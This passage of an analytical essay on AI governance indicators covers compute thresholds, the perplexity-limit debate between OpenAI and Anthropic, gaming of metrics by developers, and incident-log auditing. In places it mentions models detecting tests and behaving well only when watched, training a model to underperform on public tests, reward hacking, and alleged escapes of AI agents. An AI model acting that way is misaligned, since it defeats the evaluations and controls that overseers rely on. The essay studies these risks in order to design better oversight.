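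### Scores without an independent measure of safety

Eight companies appear in both the 2025 transparency index and the Summer 2026 safety index, and their rankings in the two are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both sets of graders relied heavily on what companies had published. A company that writes good documents would do well on both whether or not its models were safe. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

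The safety index includes some evidence that companies don't write themselves, such as benchmark results, lawsuits and reported incidents. Reviewers found that good benchmark results often coexisted with serious harm in actual use. Models may also detect that they are being tested. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly do, according to a December 2026 item in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

A different problem with incident counts is that popular products have more incidents. A company with a billion users and 100 serious incidents has one for every 10 million users. A company with 10 million users and five incidents looks much better in the news, but its rate is five times as high.

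Outsiders could run the same tests on all the models and compare the results with the grades. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model held up in its tests, while testers broke those of a Google model and an xAI model for under $300 each. The two models that held up come from the top two companies in the safety index, but with only four companies, that would happen by chance one time in six.

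Even with a perfect measure of safety, the correlation between grades and safety across only nine companies would have to be above about 0.67 before a standard statistical test could distinguish it from chance. Researchers could learn more by testing every model a company releases and checking whether safety rises after the company's grade does. They would need to keep the test results out of the grade, or companies would have a reason to game the independent measure too.

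## Legal texts and proposals: the indicators AI developers face now

Two laws now in force carry penalties, unlike the scorecards in the previous section. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2, 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

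The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most powerful models can meet the AI Act's safety duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show their compliance another way. Full third-party audits and a limit on how well models may predict text are still proposals.

| Indicator | What is public | Cheapest way to satisfy it without becoming safer | Is it causal? | Who can verify it | What it still tells an observer |
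|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The threshold, but rarely a developer's own figure | Train just below the threshold | It affects capability, not safeguards | A regulator with the developer's computing records | A model above the threshold was expensive and is probably capable |
| Published safety framework | The text, sometimes with redactions | Promise little, in vague terms | Only if staff act on it | Anyone can read it | What the company has agreed to be held to |
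| Adherence to the framework | Mostly the company's own statements | Weaken a promise before breaking it | Yes, if the promise is demanding | Staff, and regulators with access | Little, without an inspection |
| Incident-report deadlines | The deadlines, and in California yearly anonymised summaries | Look for fewer incidents | Slightly, if others learn from the reports | Staff, and auditors with access to logs | That the reported incidents happened |
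| Evaluation results | Summaries | Test the model half-heartedly | No, a result is a sign of safety | Outside evaluators with access to the model | A finding of danger is credible, but a finding of no danger is much less so |
| Third-party audit (proposed) | A summary of the findings | Hire a lenient auditor or narrow the scope | Only if it leads to repairs | Whoever supervises the auditor | It depends on what the auditor could see |
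| Perplexity limit (proposed) | Some developers' own figures | Make the score worse but not the product | Partly, since it holds back one source of capability | An auditor with the training code and data | An early warning of a more capable model |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties. SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York also uses the 10²⁶ threshold, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

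Compute determines only which developers have duties, not how safe they are, but a model below the threshold also avoids the other indicators. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. According to a forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes training after the initial stage. A reply there notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to be above the threshold. If any model is, SB 53's company-wide duties apply to Anthropic, but the law requires it to publish reports only on new models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

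Nobody has to game this metric for it to lose its meaning. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about six times less compute each year. A capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP would then need 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. Anthropic has called since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, but at this rate a tenfold cut buys only

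ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.3 years.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as self-serving. But the disclosure also advertises Anthropic's efficiency.

Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws assumed AI would become more capable through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer when they answer. A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer.

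A developer can also avoid the threshold on purpose. It could stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or use a large unreleased model to write training data for a smaller one. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate such data, while SB 53's definition mentions only the training run and later modifications. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, so staying under the threshold is a less reliable way to avoid obligations in the EU.

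### The proposal to limit perplexity

If compute no longer tracks capability, regulators could try to measure capability more directly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came next, its average loss over *N* tokens is

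loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower scores.

Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of training. The losses fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. He suggests that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

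According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that perplexity sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't max out as ordinary benchmarks do, and gives warning of abilities that nobody has tested for yet. Developers can also measure it before the later, possibly riskier stages of training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the measure on November 30. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

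This limit on capability gives developers a reason to make their models look less capable than they are, which is the opposite of the incentive a pass mark creates.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

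The measure does not cover reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心 gives the figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
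| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much this matters, using models with public weights. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit had pushed every company to concentrate on the later stages.

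Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. Customers don't choose a model for its low loss, so a developer can worsen its score at almost no expense. It could change how training winds down, train partly for some goal other than predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model isn't used to, and none of these need weaken the finished product. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the one it has, and Kaplan thinks auditors would catch the lie more easily. This seems right about honest testing, but a developer could also train a model to detect the index's public tests and do badly only on those, much as Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test.

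Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming the loss. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur. Auditors would notice that, but a subtler version could work well. Suppose one token in every hundred in the test text is a symbol that programmers can easily do without, and the developer trains its model to give that symbol a thousandth of its proper probability. This adds

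0.01 × ln 1,000 = 0.07

to the loss. OpenAI's November model would go from 0.73 to 0.80, which would make it look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra.

A distortion of 0.07 would gain the developer a little over five months at OpenAI's recent rate of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

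Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores. He also compared four Claude models that entered the later stages of training together. The model with the weakest pretraining scored 3.19 on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, and the one with the strongest scored 2.67.

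Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary. The model with the best score was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of the test. There is also evidence for the opposite view, since OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives human monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the AI models used as monitors will improve as well.

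### What the two companies disagree about

Pachocki had already conceded much of this. Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he names himself, including the neglect of progress outside pretraining and the problem of comparing companies. He also proposed basing limits on perplexity together with other measurements, so the objection to using perplexity alone doesn't apply to his scheme. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, alongside capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The argument is mainly over how much weight to give a measure that is so easy to distort, though so far no one has shown that a developer has distorted it.

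Readers can't tell from the published figures which company is ahead. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that each company measures loss on its own private code. Claude 1, from 2023, has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, far below the 0.732 of OpenAI's latest model, but it was certainly not the better model.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on how a model divides text into tokens. If two models each have a total loss of 20 on a passage, the one that divides it into 25 tokens averages 0.8 per token, while the one that divides it into 40 averages 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would remove this problem.

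Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test text. If the text were published in advance, a developer could train its model to predict it badly, so an auditor could instead use randomly chosen passages written after training had finished. The auditor would still need the training code and data to look for tricks like the missing letter, and might have to train the model a little further to see whether its loss fell suspiciously fast.

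Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its flaws, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Their other main worry is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use. If a company broke the agreement, or a thief passed the algorithms to a rival, AI capabilities could jump.

### Published frameworks and adherence to them

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Under the EU Code, developers write a similar document and send the full text to the Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

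Neither set of rules specifies how much risk is acceptable, so the easiest framework to follow is one that promises little. Some companies have already weakened their pledges, as the previous section described. Now that companies are legally required to follow their frameworks, a specific promise is more informative than it was when they could break it freely, but they also have another reason to avoid making one.

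How much a reader can learn about a company's conduct from its framework therefore depends on the penalty and the chance of detection. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The EU can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue and a 10% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Under the Californian penalty, the company could save money by dropping a safeguard that costs $5 million a year, though it would also have to consider its reputation and the possibility that one lapse might count as many violations.

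Outsiders can read a developer's framework, but they can't see whether its engineers follow it. SB 53 bans misleading statements about compliance and protects employees who report certain dangers, so a developer that lies risks being reported by its own staff.

### Evaluation results under the EU Code

Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that has signed the Code must send the AI Office a report that includes the results of its safety evaluations. The Code normally also requires independent outside evaluators. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified.

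Many of these evaluations check whether a model can do something dangerous, so here too the developer benefits from a low score. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what must be true before a low score is reassuring. The evaluators must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm, used test tasks that any model capable of the real harm could complete, and brought out the model's full ability.

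Results are easiest to game through the last condition. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, an evaluator who tries once has a 95% chance of seeing it fail, while one who tries 100 times has a 99.4% chance of seeing at least one success. A developer could try only once to save money and still report the result truthfully. A success is therefore more informative than a failure.

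Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart propose that developers publish and justify all such assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that development stop if the justifications are inadequate. Publishing the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the time spent would make results easier to interpret, but requiring development to stop is a much stronger demand. They argue that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for AI systems acting on their own, so a regulator that applied the rule strictly would have to halt work on the most advanced models now. If it accepted weak justifications instead, developers would soon learn which standard wording it would approve.

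### Incident-reporting deadlines

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the EU Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

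California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer with weak monitoring has fewer reports to file and can more easily meet every deadline. The public can't tell whether a good record reflects prompt reporting or weak monitoring, because the reports are confidential and the state publishes only anonymised yearly summaries, the first due in January 2027.

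The definition of an incident matters even more than the deadline. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing. The Rupture Brief reports a further allegation that in July hundreds of agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for more than two days. McCandlish says that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, causes harm on a catastrophic scale, or involves the model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A company could therefore lose control of its agents many times without having to report it.

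### Third-party audits

All these indicators would be more useful if someone independent could check them. SB 53 makes developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits of whole companies, including their security, internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm before its release.

The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which it calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The paper recommends the next level, which gives auditors more access to private information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Passing an audit this year is therefore better evidence that a company's documents are in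 order than that they are true.

A company that wants an easy audit can pick a lenient firm, limit what the auditor examines or tidy up before the visit. The proposal would ban shopping around for a favourable auditor, require disclosure of financial ties, and set up a body to supervise auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Findings would also lapse automatically once the conditions behind them change, for example when a company modifies the model, which is more precise than a fixed expiry date. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain business from the plan, though they are also the people most likely to know what companies currently hide.

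The paper calls for audit procedures that are transparent where feasible and criteria that are protected against gaming. These aims conflict if the auditor publishes everything it will examine. The auditor can meet both by publishing the rule for random selection but keeping the selected items secret, and incident reports are a good place to try this.

### Checking incident reports against the logs

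A raw count of reported incidents puts honest developers at a disadvantage. If two developers each have 200 incidents and one reports 170 while the other reports 50, the more honest one looks more than three times as dangerous. A regulator could instead measure the share of its incidents that each developer reports.

The rule, including its definition of an incident, would be public. After the year ends and the deadline for reports has passed, an auditor draws the developer's log files at random and reads them until it has found 20 reportable incidents. It then checks how many of the 20 the developer had already reported. If the developer had reported 17, the estimated share of incidents reported is 17/20 = 85%.

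With only 20 incidents, the estimate is rough, and the exact 95% interval runs from 62% to 97%. Even so, a developer that reported only 60% of its incidents would have a 1.6% chance of scoring 17 or more out of 20. With 200 incidents and the same proportion, the interval would narrow to about 79% to 90%.

The share also makes the raw count useful again, because

estimated total = reported incidents ÷ share reported.

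A developer with 170 genuine reports and a share of 85% probably had about 200 incidents, with a range of 176 to 274 based on the interval for the share. The regulator can use that estimate to judge safety and the share to judge honesty. A developer can no longer lower its estimated total just by withholding reports, since that lowers both the report count and the share.

The scheme has three practical requirements.

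- **Complete logs.** The auditor can't draw a file that doesn't exist. It could test for gaps by setting off harmless incidents of its own and checking that they appear. If all 30 of 30 appear, it can be 95% confident that the logs miss fewer than 10% of such events.
- **A clear definition.** The auditor has to apply the definition itself, without asking the developer which events count. The definition should include near misses, or a developer with 80 escapes and no injuries would leave nothing to sample.
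- **Access.** Logs contain private conversations and trade secrets, so auditors might have to read them on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests for sensitive material.

If one log file in 500 contains an incident, finding 20 incidents means reading about 10,000 files, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each. An AI model could pick out suspicious files first, as long as the auditor also reads a random sample of the files it rejects. The auditor must also avoid favouring long incidents. An incident spread over 50 files is 50 times as likely to be sampled as one in a single file, so the auditor should count an incident only when the sampled file is the one in which it began.

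Developers could still game the share. One could report thousands of trivial events, so that almost anything the auditor found would already be on file. To prevent this, the auditor could sample the reports and publish how many describe real incidents. Another developer might report 17 minor incidents and hide three disasters, which also gives 85%, so the regulator should publish a separate share for serious incidents. Moving risky work to a system that keeps no logs would be the hardest trick to catch, because test incidents wouldn't reveal a system that the auditor doesn't know about, although computing bills and network records might.

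As in Lazear's comparison with speed traps, the secret draw works only if penalties are heavy enough. If the auditor finds 20 of 200 incidents, each hidden incident has a 10% chance of being found. If disclosing an incident would cost the company $2 million in lost business, the fine for hiding it has to exceed $20 million to make reporting worthwhile. The regulator could also examine more logs, or reduce the lost business by keeping the details of promptly reported incidents confidential.

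Unlike a bank of test questions, the logs remain useful after the regulator has sampled them, because new ones are created each year. Even a developer that has seen every previous sample can't predict which files the auditor will open next.
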